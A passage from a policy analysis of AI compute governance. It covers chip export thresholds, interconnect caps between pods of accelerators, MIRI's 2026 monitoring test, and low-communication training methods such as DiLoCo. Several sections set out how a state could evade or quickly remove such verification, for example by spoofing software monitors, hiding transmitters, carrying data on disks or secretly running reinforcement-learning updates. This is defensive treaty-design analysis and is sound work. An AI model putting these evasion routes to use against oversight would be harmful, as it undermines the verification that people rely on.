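| Most restricted | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most restricted | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Second group | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| Second group | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

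Without the density test, once the link rate no longer counted, a designer could divide one powerful chip into several small ones, each with a score below 4,800, and connect them with fast links. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, describes this as the kind of workaround the Bureau wanted to prevent. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19.5. A quarter of an H100 would score only 3,960 but have the same density, so it would still need a licence.

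The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so neither could pass the new test however slow its links were. Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its score of 2,368 and density of about 2.9 put it just outside the second group. Because the Bureau no longer counted links, Nvidia restored NVLink to the H100's 900 GB/s and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100's, at 4,000 GB/s.

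The two rules therefore led to chips with opposite limitations. The H800 matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has less than half its link rate, while the H20 matches its link rate but has 15% of its arithmetic speed. Slower links reduce the share of a chip's rated speed that a developer achieves in practice, and DeepSeek's work shows how much of that loss good software can recover. The H20's slower arithmetic lowers the rated speed itself, which software cannot raise. Matching the arithmetic speed of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would take about 13,700 H20s. A state with the money could still buy them, but it would also have to house, power and connect them.

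The H20 suits inference, which depends heavily on memory speed. US policy on the chip has changed repeatedly. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. According to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator, the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory rate, its link rate or a combination of them, which brought links back into the criteria after eighteen months. In August 2025 the government agreed to license H20 sales in exchange for 15% of the revenue, while Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved customers in China if the government received 25%. Since January 2026 the Bureau has considered licences case by case for chips with a score below 21,000 and a memory rate below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions without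 any reduction in its link speed. Even so, Nvidia assumed no data-centre sales to China in its August 2026 revenue forecast.

### What this means for a training cap

DeepSeek's success doesn't show whether an interconnect limit could support a treaty, mainly because the American limit was so mild. Each DeepSeek server had eight 400-gigabit cards, so it could send 3,200 gigabits a second to other servers, 128 times the 25-gigabit threshold in MIRI's draft treaty. The H800's links within the server were even faster, at 1,600 gigabits a second per chip in each direction.

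The slowdown is also not proportional to the cut in bandwidth. In the calculation for the 70-billion-weight model, reducing the H100's links from 450 to 200 GB/s made training 20% longer. At 20 GB/s, training would take about 4.5 times as long because the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. A developer could avoid some of this slowdown by following DeepSeek and no longer splitting layers across chips, but each chip would then need to hold more of the model, and more traffic would go over the network between servers.

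DeepSeek could use that workaround because the Bureau limited only the traffic inside the server. A cap on traffic between pods, with full-speed links inside each pod, would block it. V3's heaviest traffic ran among 64 chips in eight servers, and one complete copy of the model occupied 1,024 chips. With pods of eight chips, V3 would have had to send its expert traffic through the capped links. Developers would need different models or low-communication training methods, and experience with the H800 provides little evidence on how well those work.

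The Bureau restricted what Nvidia could sell from October 2022 onwards but left the A100s already in China unchanged. A treaty would also have to deal with millions of existing accelerators that have fast links. Their owners can't turn an H100 into an H800. They could disconnect or throttle the links, but a state that broke the treaty might quickly reverse this. Permanent limits are realistic only for new chips, and they would become effective as the old ones wore out.

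Two lessons from these chips carry over to a treaty. First, designers build up to the threshold a government sets, as Nvidia did with both the H800 and the H20, so a limit on one property of a chip needs to be paired with limits on the properties that can replace it. Second, software improves to work around a limit. DeepSeek had a bit under two years between the H800's launch and V3's release, and it has since published its scheduling method and communication software. A state breaking out in 2027 would start with that work already done. To estimate how much delay a proposed limit would cause, negotiators should therefore test it against the best software available, run by people who have had time to adapt to the limit.

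## Capping the links between groups of chips

The main proposals for a training cap would restrict the network that DeepSeek relied on to make up for the slow links inside its servers. They would keep full-speed links within a pod of perhaps 72 or 128 chips but cap traffic into and out of it. Inference could still run at normal speed because it sends little more than text across that boundary, but training one model across many pods would become very slow.

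### From the Fixed Set to the capped pod

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the idea in 2024 under the name Fixed Set. A Fixed Set is a small group of chips with fast links to each other that the owner can't easily connect to other chips. The manufacturer would build in the restriction, so it could only affect new chips, as with the H800.

Scher and Thiergart moved the restriction into the networking equipment, where it can also cover chips already in use. Their example pod has 128 H100s, the number Meta gave each copy of Llama 3.1 405B during most of its training. A device at the pod's boundary has a physical switch. In one position, the device passes ordinary data-centre traffic at about 400 gigabits a second (Gbit/s), and in the other it passes only 1 megabit a second (Mbit/s). Cameras and random inspections confirm the switch's position, and inspectors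 check that nobody has replaced an approved slow cable with a faster one that looks the same. The inspectors never need to see the model, its data or its code. Scher and Thiergart would ideally set separate limits for incoming and outgoing traffic, since a pod that generates long answers to short questions sends and receives very little.

### How long one exchange takes

The effect of a cap depends on the size of the gradient. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion weights, so its gradient is 1.34 terabytes (TB) at two bytes per value. Each copy of the model has to send at least that much and receive as much back. The usual averaging method sends about twice that amount, so the times below are underestimates.

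The proposed ceilings differ enormously. The loosest is the 25 Gbit/s cluster threshold in MIRI's draft treaty, and the tightest is Scher and Thiergart's. Another comes from *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the company Lucid Computing for a system it has not yet built.

| Ceiling | Applies to | In bytes | One exchange of 1.34 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Gbit/s (MIRI's draft treaty) | Links between machines | 3.1 GB/s | 7 minutes |
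| 1 Gbit/s (Lucid Computing) | Pod of 72 chips | 125 MB/s | 3 hours |
| 8 Mbit/s (MIRI's July 2026 test) | Server with 2 chips | 1 MB/s | 15.5 days |
| 1 Mbit/s (Scher and Thiergart) | Pod of 128 chips | 125 KB/s | 124 days |

Comparing these proposals requires care with units, because network engineers count bits and most other people count bytes, which are eight times larger. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s is an eighth of MIRI's 1 MB/s. Written as 125 KB/s, it is easy to confuse with Lucid's 125 MB/s, which is a thousand times higher. The report on the July test recommends 1 to 10 Mbit/s in one passage and 1 MB/s in another, which are consistent because 1 MB/s is 8 Mbit/s.

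Even the loosest ceiling in the table would make ordinary training impractically slow. MIRI considers ten seconds a reasonable order of magnitude for one training step. At that pace, V3's 54-day run would have had about 470,000 steps. If each step also had to wait seven minutes for an exchange, the run would have taken six and a half years.

### Why the proposed ceilings are so much lower

Against ordinary training of a 671-billion-weight model, a ceiling of about 11 Gbit/s would be enough for the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart ask for. They propose one roughly ten thousand times lower because a developer facing a cap would switch to low-communication training, in which groups of chips work alone for many steps and then exchange compressed results. Their calculation uses Llama 3.1 405B:

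1. The gradient is about 810 GB, and Meta's training steps took 6.2 seconds, so each pod needs about 131 GB/s in each direction.
2. In inference, Meta measured about 5,000 input tokens a second on 16 chips. That scales to 40,000 on 128 chips. At 17 bits per token, the pod needs 85 KB/s.
3. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.
4. If the pods exchange results only every 100 steps and compress them to a hundredth of their size, training needs 13.1 MB/s.
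5. A ceiling of 131 KB/s would slow even that training a hundredfold. Scher and Thiergart settle on 125 KB/s, or 1 Mbit/s.

Low-communication training thus shrinks the gap between training and inference from a factor of 1.5 million to about 150. After the hundredfold slowdown, inference has only about 1.5 times the bandwidth it needs. Scher and Thiergart call the fourth step a large source of error. It multiplies two savings from separate experiments. The compression result also comes from fine-tuning an existing model and may not hold when training one from scratch.

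Scher and Thiergart also consider developers who split a model across pods instead of copying it to each one. In pipeline parallelism, each pod holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results for every token to the next pod. These results take up far less space than a full set of gradients, but at least 1,000 times as much space as the tokens. Scher and Thiergart imagine 128 pods that claim to run inference but actually train one very deep model. If the model represents each token with only 5,000 numbers, a cap of 125 KB/s lets through the results for 12.5 tokens a second. Even with hundredfold compression, training would run about 2,000 times slower than Llama's did.

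Faster inference has since used up the margin in the calculation. MIRI estimated in 2026 that DeepSeek-R1 runs at up to about 10,000 tokens a second per chip, or 1.4 MB/s for a 72-chip pod at two bytes per token. That is eleven times Scher and Thiergart's ceiling. It also exceeds the 1 MB/s cap proposed in the same MIRI report, so a compliant 72-chip pod running at full speed would hit the cap.

MIRI probably chose 1 MB/s based on tests on servers with two chips, but a cap has to scale with the number of chips in the pod. MIRI's estimate for inference is about 20 KB/s per chip. The proposals allow about 1 KB/s per chip in Scher and Thiergart's pod, 500 KB/s in MIRI's test servers and 1.7 MB/s in Lucid's rack.

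A cap that scales with the number of chips lets larger pods exchange gradients faster, because the gradient doesn't grow with the pod. At 20 KB/s per chip, a pod of 72 chips needs almost 11 days to exchange V3's gradient, while a pod of 1,024 chips needs 18 hours. The larger pod also finishes each training step faster. An agreement that sets the cap per chip therefore needs a separate limit on pod size.

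According to combined figures from MIRI and from Scher and Thiergart, training a 671-billion-weight model with ten-second steps needs 13.4 MB/s after both hundredfold savings, while inference on a 72-chip pod needs 1.4 MB/s. A cap just high enough for inference would then slow training only about ninefold. The slowdown could be larger, because most inference is slower than 10,000 tokens a second per chip, and Scher and Thiergart expect that software could compress text to less than one bit per token, which would allow a much lower cap. It could be smaller if training methods improve further.

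Lucid bases its looser cap on the needs of inference. It estimates that a 72-chip rack serving a model with six trillion weights can read at most 450,000 tokens a second, or 5 to 6 MB/s of text including web protocol overhead. Requests full of images could take 30 to 60 MB/s. Lucid sets the cap at twice the worst case, averaged over a minute, so that a compliant operator would hardly notice it.

Lucid claims that the cap would still make a forbidden run at least 350 times as expensive, but only for a model ten times larger than the one each pod can serve. Lucid estimates that training a model with 60 trillion weights takes about 480 TB of memory, while each rack has 13.5 TB of fast memory. One copy of the model would have to be spread over 36 racks, so traffic that normally uses the fastest links would have to pass through the capped ones. Lucid would also route incoming requests to pods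 at random, so that a pod could not reliably send its results to the pod that needs them next.

The 350-fold claim rests on estimates that an AI model produced and nobody has tested on hardware. By the same analysis, the multiple could fall to about 25 if the owner is allowed to choose which pods sit behind which router, so Lucid wants auditors to reshuffle the assignment regularly.

The design offers little protection against training a model the size of V3. By Lucid's rule of eight bytes of memory per weight, V3's training state is 5.4 TB, which fits in one rack. Low-communication training would need 13.4 MB/s, about a tenth of the cap, and would run at almost full speed. Lucid excludes models of this size from its claim, but the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP still applies to them, since V3's training run exceeded it.

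### The July 2026 test

The published evidence from real accelerators comes from one small experiment that Diana Sarbakysh and Art Moskvin ran for MIRI's governance team, supervised by Aaron Scher, a co-author of the 2024 proposal. They rented two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gbit/s Ethernet link. A program on each server read the network counters every 15 seconds, and the charts show five-minute averages.

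| Workload | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two small language models | 2–3 GB/s, continuously |
| Low-communication training | Bursts of 150–200 MB/s, almost nothing in between |
| Image generation, one request every two seconds | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Video generation (clips of about five seconds) | Below 1 MB/s, with long quiet stretches |
| Text generation with a 70-billion-weight model | About 10 KB/s |

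Ordinary training thus produced 200,000 to 300,000 times as much traffic as text generation. This is partly because the text model fitted inside one server, so only requests and answers crossed the link. Legal inference with a larger model spread over both servers would have produced far more traffic.

At one request every two seconds, image generation reached 70% of the proposed 1 MB/s cap on servers with just two older chips. A busier server would exceed the cap. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also set an alarm for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 0.56 MB/s. A server that made images at 700 KB/s for an hour would set off the alarm while staying below the cap.

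Loading a model would also take too long under these limits. A 671-billion-weight model stored at one byte per weight would need almost eight days to enter a pod at 1 MB/s, and Llama 3.1 405B at two bytes per weight would need about 75 days under Scher and Thiergart's ceiling. They would therefore let each pod use its fast connection briefly, for instance once every 48 hours. At 400 Gbit/s, Llama would load in about 16 seconds.

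A cheating developer could use the same window to exchange training results. With ten-second steps, the copies would have to work alone for about 17,000 steps between exchanges, compared with 100 to 500 in the experiments that Scher and Thiergart cite. MIRI points out that loading a model, unlike training, moves data one way, so the window could also be open for incoming data only. As an alternative, MIRI suggests passing the weights through a server that the verifier trusts.

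To simulate cheating, Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained an 8-billion-parameter model on two servers that exchanged results only every 500 steps. This cut total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the bursts were still more than a hundred times the 1 MB/s threshold, and the monitor flagged them.

These measurements come from an uncapped link with an alarm on it, and an alarm would not delay a state that openly breaks the agreement. Under a hard cap of 1 MB/s, the 100 GB would have taken about 28 hours to transfer. The ordinary run moved its 10 TB at 2 to 3 GB/s, which implies that it lasted a little over an hour. A hard cap would therefore have made the low-communication run roughly twenty times as long as the ordinary run, well short of the hundredfold slowdown that Scher and Thiergart want. The ratio would be different on a rack with more computing power, but the size of the difference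 can't be determined from this test.

The experiment has other limits, most of which MIRI acknowledges. It used only four chips, the models were small, and both servers lacked the NVLink connections of real training machines. The monitor was ordinary software on computers that the supposed cheat controls, and MIRI calls this version trivial to spoof. It watched only the main network card and the connections inside the server, so it would have missed traffic over any other card. A developer could also time short bursts to fall between two 15-second readings, though a large transfer would eventually show up in the hourly total. MIRI's first priority for further work is to repeat the experiment on better hardware, and its second is to make serious attempts to defeat the monitor.

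### Training under a cap that stays in place

A cap on the links between pods does not slow training inside a pod. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 128 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about 230 days. A rack of 72 newer chips, each worth two and a half H100s, takes about 160 days, and a pod of 1,024 H100s takes less than a month. Each of these runs would exceed the draft treaty's ceiling without sending any gradients between pods. If the agreement instead bans runs of 10^27 FLOP, the 72-chip rack would need more than 400 years to reach that limit.

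The cap may be less effective against reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. Most of the computation is inference, because it consists of running the model to produce the attempts. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* describes a developer that generates attempts on the 95% of its chips that inspectors watch, and calculates the updates to the model on the other 5% in secret data centres. The attempts are mostly text, so they pass through a cap easily.

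But the updated model has to be sent back to the pods, and how long that takes depends heavily on the cap. At one byte per weight, V3 is a 671 GB file. Sending it to a pod takes an hour and a half at Lucid's 125 MB/s, almost eight days at 1 MB/s and two months at 125 KB/s. If each pod has a window of fast transfer every 48 hours, the developer could update its pods that often. MIRI leaves to future work whether reinforcement learning still yields large gains under these conditions. It also defers the question of LoRA, which trains only a small number of added weights and so has much less data to exchange.

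Developers might also bypass the capped link. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case transmitters are hidden inside. A hidden link as fast as a 5G phone, at 500 Mbit/s, would carry 62.5 MB/s. That is 500 times their ceiling and more than enough for the low-communication training in their calculation. An ordinary disk can hold the 1.34 TB gradient, so staff could also carry data by hand. Inspectors would therefore have to control disks as well as cables.

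*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verification, predicts that totals such as a model's training computation, or the split between training and inference, would not be enough to catch covert development. Traffic volume is a similarly coarse measure, and MIRI accepts that a cap cannot show which model a pod is running. This matters less for breakout, which happens in the open, than for secret cheating.

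### How long an owner needs to remove a cap

How easily a cap can be undone depends on where it is placed. Scher and Thiergart count the ease of changing network limits as both a strength and a weakness. Parties can adjust the limits as technology changes, and a government that might want to leave the treaty later will be more willing to sign it. But they write that a new government could very easily break the agreement.

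The estimates below are for a site with 100,000 H100s after the inspectors have left. They assume that 130 workers each work ten hours a day, that connecting a cable takes five minutes and replacing a network card takes 15 minutes, and that all the necessary parts are already on site.

| Where the cap sits | What the owner does | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Program on the owner's servers | Stops it | Minutes |
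| Settings of ordinary switches | Loads the old settings | Hours |
| Device with a slow and a fast position | Turns about 780 switches | Under a day |
| Network card that the owner can configure | Changes the settings | Hours |
| Network card that only the verifier can configure | Replaces 100,000 cards | About 19 days |
| Missing cables between pods | Connects about 300,000 links | About 19 days |
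| Locked setting in the chip | Finds a flaw and applies it to every chip | Hours to months |
| Fixed circuits in the chip | Replaces the chips | No practical way to remove it |

The cap that Scher and Thiergart describe is among the quickest to undo. Their device needs a fast position so that pods can load models, which means the fast network is already installed. At ten minutes per pod, 13 people could turn every switch to the fast position in one working day. A version without a fast position would be harder to undo, but loading a new model would take weeks.

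Network cards offer a middle option. Amodo Design, an engineering company, built a prototype in 2026 that limits the bandwidth of a tray, the drawer-like unit that holds a few of a rack's accelerators. The prototype uses data-processing units (DPUs), which Amodo Design's *Network Traffic Hashing* describes as programmable network processors that have their own memory and cores and sit between the network and the server's main processor. A limiter on a DPU can therefore run separately from the server's software. In principle, a verifier could keep the DPU's passwords and cryptographic keys, so that the server's owner could not change the limit by reprogramming the server.

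MIRI cites the prototype as support for the idea but reports no performance figures or attempts to bypass it. Amodo's published DPU measurements come from a harder task, computing a digital fingerprint of every packet on a 400 Gbit/s link as a record for later checks. Nvidia's BlueField-3 DPU reached only about 162 Gbit/s, and Amodo concluded that DPUs were not suitable. A bandwidth limiter only has to count bytes and hold back the excess, so this result is weak evidence against it.

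The bigger weakness is that the owner can bypass the DPU. H100 servers usually have eight other network cards, one per accelerator. Inspectors would have to remove or disable these, and the owner could put them back. If the owner has 100,000 spare cards, replacing the locked ones takes about as long as recabling the site. A large purchase of network cards by a state that has agreed to limit its network would be a warning sign.

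A cap inside the chip could last longest, but poor chip security could undermine it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, argue that existing commercial security features would often fail in a contest between states, because manufacturers design them against weaker attackers and rush new chips to market, and buyers can rarely judge how secure the chips are. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could develop a design together or build overlapping parts, so that each side can trust the whole without trusting every component.

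The delay from a chip lock is hard to estimate because a state can secretly look for flaws before it breaks the agreement. This research needs only a few chips, and even if it took months, it would not lengthen the breakout itself. If the flaw is in the chip's software, engineers could unlock 100,000 chips in hours. If unlocking means opening each chip's casing and takes an hour per chip, the same 130 workers would need about eleven weeks.

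These delays matter less when the training run that follows is longer. If a state seizes a complete cluster, the time it takes to remove the cap adds directly to its breakout time. But a run of 10^27 FLOP takes 100,000 H100s almost ten months, so 19 days of cabling adds less than 7%.

The state can do a training run of 10^24 FLOP after reconnecting only part of the site. The 130 workers can reconnect about 5,200 chips a day. If the state stops at 12,000 chips and starts training, cabling and training take about two and a half days each. The cap would therefore lengthen the breakout from seven hours to roughly five days, which still gives other governments less than a week to respond. This estimate assumes that the cables and switches are already on site. If the state first has to find or buy them, getting the parts could take far longer than connecting them.

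## Training methods that need little communication

An interconnect limit delays training only if training needs heavy, constant traffic between chips. Dispersal relies on the same assumption when slow lines connect the sites, and MIRI names better distributed training methods as the main threat to dispersal. Scher and Thiergart's cap allows for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic from less frequent exchanges and compression, based on separate experiments with each. Researchers have since combined the two methods to train a model with 72 billion weights over internet lines. The largest run of this kind used about a thousandth of the computation needed for frontier models, partly because the organisers had few chips. A state with a large stock of chips would not face that limit.

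### How DiLoCo works

Most of these runs use some version of DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. The developer divides the chips into groups, with fast links inside each group and slow links between them. Each group holds a full copy of the model, which makes memory another quantity that an agreement could limit. Training then proceeds in rounds:

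1. All groups start with the same weights, θ.
2. Each group trains alone for H steps on its own share of the data. Group m ends up with slightly different weights, θ_m.
3. Each group calculates its total change, Δ_m = θ − θ_m.
4. The groups exchange these changes and average them into a single Δ.
5. Every group takes an "outer step" from the old weights: θ_new = θ − α × Δ. The number α sets the size of the step.

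If α is 1, the new weights are the average of the groups' weights. DiLoCo adds momentum, so each outer step also continues some of the movement from earlier rounds. This gives much better models than plain averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) reported in *DiLoCo* that eight groups matched ordinary training on a collection of web text while communicating 500 times less.

The average traffic that a group sends is:

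average traffic = S / (H × t)

Here S is the size of the update, H is the number of local steps and t is the time per step. Raising H or shrinking S lowers the traffic. But the copies of the model drift apart if they train separately for too long, and compression discards part of each update.

### A worked example

Covenant-72B is the largest training run over the internet with a published token count and test scores. Up to 20 groups, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, after about 20 minutes of computing.

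The software also compresses the updates. From each block of 4,096 values, it sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. That takes 896 bits instead of the 131,072 needed to send the whole block at 32 bits per value, a 146-fold reduction. Each group stores the part it didn't send and adds most of it to its next update, a technique called error feedback.

| Method | Update size | Time between exchanges | Average traffic sent |
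|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 288 GB | 40 seconds | 7.2 GB/s |
| Exchange every 30 steps | 288 GB | 20 minutes | 240 MB/s |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 1.6 MB/s |

Together, the two savings cut the traffic about 4,400-fold. Measured against the 16-bit gradients that Scher and Thiergart started from, the saving is about 2,200-fold, less than a quarter of the 10,000-fold they allowed for. The run does settle one of their doubts, about whether heavy compression would work when training a model from scratch.

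Incoming traffic was much heavier, because each group downloaded the updates of all the others. With 20 groups, that comes to about 37 GB a round. At 1 MB/s, the cap in MIRI's July test, the download would take more than ten hours and the run would be about 30 times slower. A more efficient averaging method might reduce the slowdown, so negotiators shouldn't assume it would be at least that large.

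Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication per round, over lines of at most 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads, and conclude that the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 37 GB takes ten minutes to arrive at 500 Mbit/s. If each group had a single 500 Mbit/s line, the chips would have been computing only about two-thirds of the time. The line limits may apply to each chip rather than each group, or the real lines may have been faster.

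### How much quality is lost

Ordinary DiLoCo lowers total traffic but not the peak, because every group sends its whole update at the end of a round. A successor, Streaming DiLoCo, lowers the peak by dividing the weights into fragments and exchanging them one at a time while the chips keep computing. Both versions send the same total, so a cap on total traffic restricts both.

Google's latest version also stops the groups from waiting for each other. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a central program that collects fragments from whichever groups are ready, updates the shared weights and sends them back. With eight groups and a 5-billion-weight model, the method averaged 69.8 in text tests, against 70.1 for ordinary training, and 58.8 against 58.7 in image tests. It used about a hundredth of the bandwidth. The two methods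 also performed about equally at 9 billion weights, the largest size compared.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a secondary account, describes the training of a model with 12 billion weights across four US regions connected by lines of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. It reports a 236-fold saving in bandwidth with no loss of quality.

Google is developing these methods mainly to make training more reliable. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the decoupled method kept 88% of the cluster's time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that could adapt to failures. Large companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep improving these methods, regardless of any treaty.

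The quality of a model trained with DiLoCo depends on the number of groups as well as the model's size. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) derives formulas that predict DiLoCo's results from smaller experiments and tests them on models with 4 billion and 10 billion weights. As predicted, DiLoCo did better than ordinary training on the same number of tokens, with less than a hundredth of the communication.

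Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws a less favourable conclusion from the same study. Going from one group to eight has the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase has the same effect, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single cluster. Both findings can be true, since DiLoCo may beat ordinary training in some settings and still get worse as the number of groups grows.

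The extra computation these methods need could slow training under an interconnect limit, even when the traffic fits through the capped links. A site with 100,000 H100s in pods of 128 has about 780 pods. By Epoch AI's rule, training across all of them would take 3.7 times as much computation, so a run of 10^27 FLOP would last about three years instead of ten months. This estimate extrapolates from a result for eight groups to nearly a hundred times as many, and better methods could reduce the extra computation.

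### The largest runs over the internet

Epoch AI calculates that ordinary training of a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 would take 5,000 years at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s. The runs below were possible only because they exchanged less data. The computation figure for INTELLECT-1 comes from Epoch AI, and the others are based on an assumed six operations per weight per token.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Reported efficiency |
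|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Computing 82% of the time |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Not given |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | Computing 94.5% of the time |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 63% of a central H100 cluster |

These efficiency figures measure different things. Covenant's 94.5% excludes discarded work. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, so the software scored each submission and used only the best. On average, it used updates from 16.9 of the 24.4 groups that submitted them, so about 30% of the submitted work was wasted. A state using its own chips would have less need for this filtering.

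Covenant-72B is roughly as good as conventionally trained models of its size from a few years earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday reasoning, it scored 80.6%, compared with Llama 2's 84.3%. Llama 2 was trained on almost twice as many tokens, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that differences in data and training recipes make the comparison imperfect. The low-communication method could therefore have reduced quality without this being visible in the scores. In the same tests, Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four options.

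Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, instead split Pluralis-8B into seven stages, so no participant held the whole model. The software compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold, and computers with the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights. Over 40 days, 330 computers took part, most of them with consumer graphics cards, and training continued through 607 departures. The training loss stayed close to that of a centralized run. In tests on a smaller model with 1 billion weights, training got worse when fewer than about 85% of participants joined the averaging.

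Other results are smaller and less certain. *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (2026) describes a 2-billion-weight model that was trained on 16 separate graphics cards over the internet and matched a centrally trained one. 0G Labs (2026) claims to have trained a 107-billion-weight model in July 2025 over 1 Gbit/s connections. Model size alone doesn't determine how much computation the run used. The company says it is retraining the model and will publish the benchmarks when it finishes.

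Training Covenant-72B took about half the 10^24 FLOP at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban a run, and roughly 50 times the level at which monitoring would begin. According to Epoch AI, Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times as much as Covenant-72B. Newer frontier models have probably used even more.

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. At those rates, internet runs would catch up in five and a half years. No internet run with published figures seems to have exceeded Covenant-72B by November 2026, so growth may have slowed.

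Epoch AI thinks bandwidth is unlikely to limit training over the internet any time soon. It expects projects that train this way to stay behind the frontier because volunteers and small companies can't gather enough chips. That obstacle would not stop a state that already has 100,000 chips from breaking a training cap.

### Companies that train across their own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, distinguishes community projects that train over the internet from large companies that train across several of their own data centres. The companies can afford dedicated fibre, so they can exchange gradients at every step and avoid the loss of quality that comes from sites training separately for long periods.

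Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. In 2025 Nvidia trained a 340-billion-weight model on about 3,000 chips, split evenly between two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart. The run was over 96% as fast as one using the same number of chips in a single data centre.

Equipment makers have since made this a product category called "scale-across" networking. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* reports that Google introduced a network called Virgo in 2026 to run a whole campus as one system, and that Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to link distant sites. In July, the data-centre company WhiteFiber (2026) announced a test link of 111.2 terabits a second over 83 kilometres of fibre, with a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds.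 At that rate, V3's 1.34 TB gradient would cross in about a tenth of a second. These are the company's own figures, and they don't measure how well a model would train over the link.

Epoch AI also modelled a much larger network, in which 4,800 kilometres of fibre connect 23 sites in the eastern United States with 10 gigawatts of power between them. The sites would train a model with 72 trillion weights, using 5 × 10^28 FLOP in about 100 days. Each training step would take about five seconds, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the sites to exchange data, which requires 6 petabits a second between neighbouring sites. These exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5%. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer single sites until they need several gigawatts, because distributed runs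 are more complicated and permits for long cables are hard to get.

For a state that breaks out openly, dedicated fibre matters more than internet training. Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were trained over slow connections, with participants who could leave at any time. A government controls its own sites, can requisition fibre from telecommunications companies, and no longer has to hide the traffic. Ordinary training of a model the size of V3, with ten-second steps, needs about 1.1 terabits a second in each direction, around 1% of the capacity WhiteFiber reports for its link. Spreading training across sites would then add little delay unless the agreement also limited the fibre and network equipment between them. Where there is no fibre, the state would have to lay it, which takes time even without permits.

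Methods for training over the internet matter more for covert training and for chips outside the agreement. They would also help a state that breaks out without fast links, because it could start training before restoring them.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning depends even less on fast links between sites, because most of the computation goes into running the model to produce attempts at tasks. Memory speed limits how fast a chip can generate text, so Epoch AI expects generating attempts to take more chip time than learning from them. Developers can also generate attempts with a version of the model that is a few updates old, which leaves time to send out new weights in the background.

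The largest reinforcement learning run over the internet is Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2. More than 800 computers generated attempts at tasks, which were used to improve an existing 32-billion-weight model. These computers used four times as much computation as the machines that calculated the updates. The run needed a finished model to start from, but a state under a training cap would still have its existing models. Prime Intellect trained its next and larger model, INTELLECT-3, in a central cluster, so internet-based reinforcement learning at that scale remains untested.

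The previous section mentioned an essay on continuing reinforcement learning under inspection. Its author, who spent about a week on the question, thinks that existing prototypes for checking inference would hardly slow such training. But the author expects that any one of three stricter checks would make it impractical with current algorithms:

- accounting for more than 95% of the computation at each site
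- wiping the chips' memory every few minutes
- recomputing outputs accurately enough that hidden data could make up less than 0.01% of the traffic.

The author guesses that a violator would then need at least a year to develop new algorithms, assuming AI systems don't greatly speed up the research. When the essay appeared, the author knew of no prototype that met any of these thresholds, but later judged the first and third checks probably workable.

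All three checks need inspectors or their equipment on site, so a state could end them on the day it broke the agreement. Until then, they would make it harder for the state to secretly improve a model on its declared chips. Without them, it could begin its breakout with a better model and so need a shorter training run.

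## Concentrating chips in monitored facilities

Inspectors can check what chips are doing only if they know where the chips are. Article V of MIRI's draft treaty would therefore bring almost all AI chips into declared facilities under international monitoring. Other governments would quickly notice if a state expelled the inspectors, but the chips would remain in working clusters on that state's territory.

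### What the draft treaty would require

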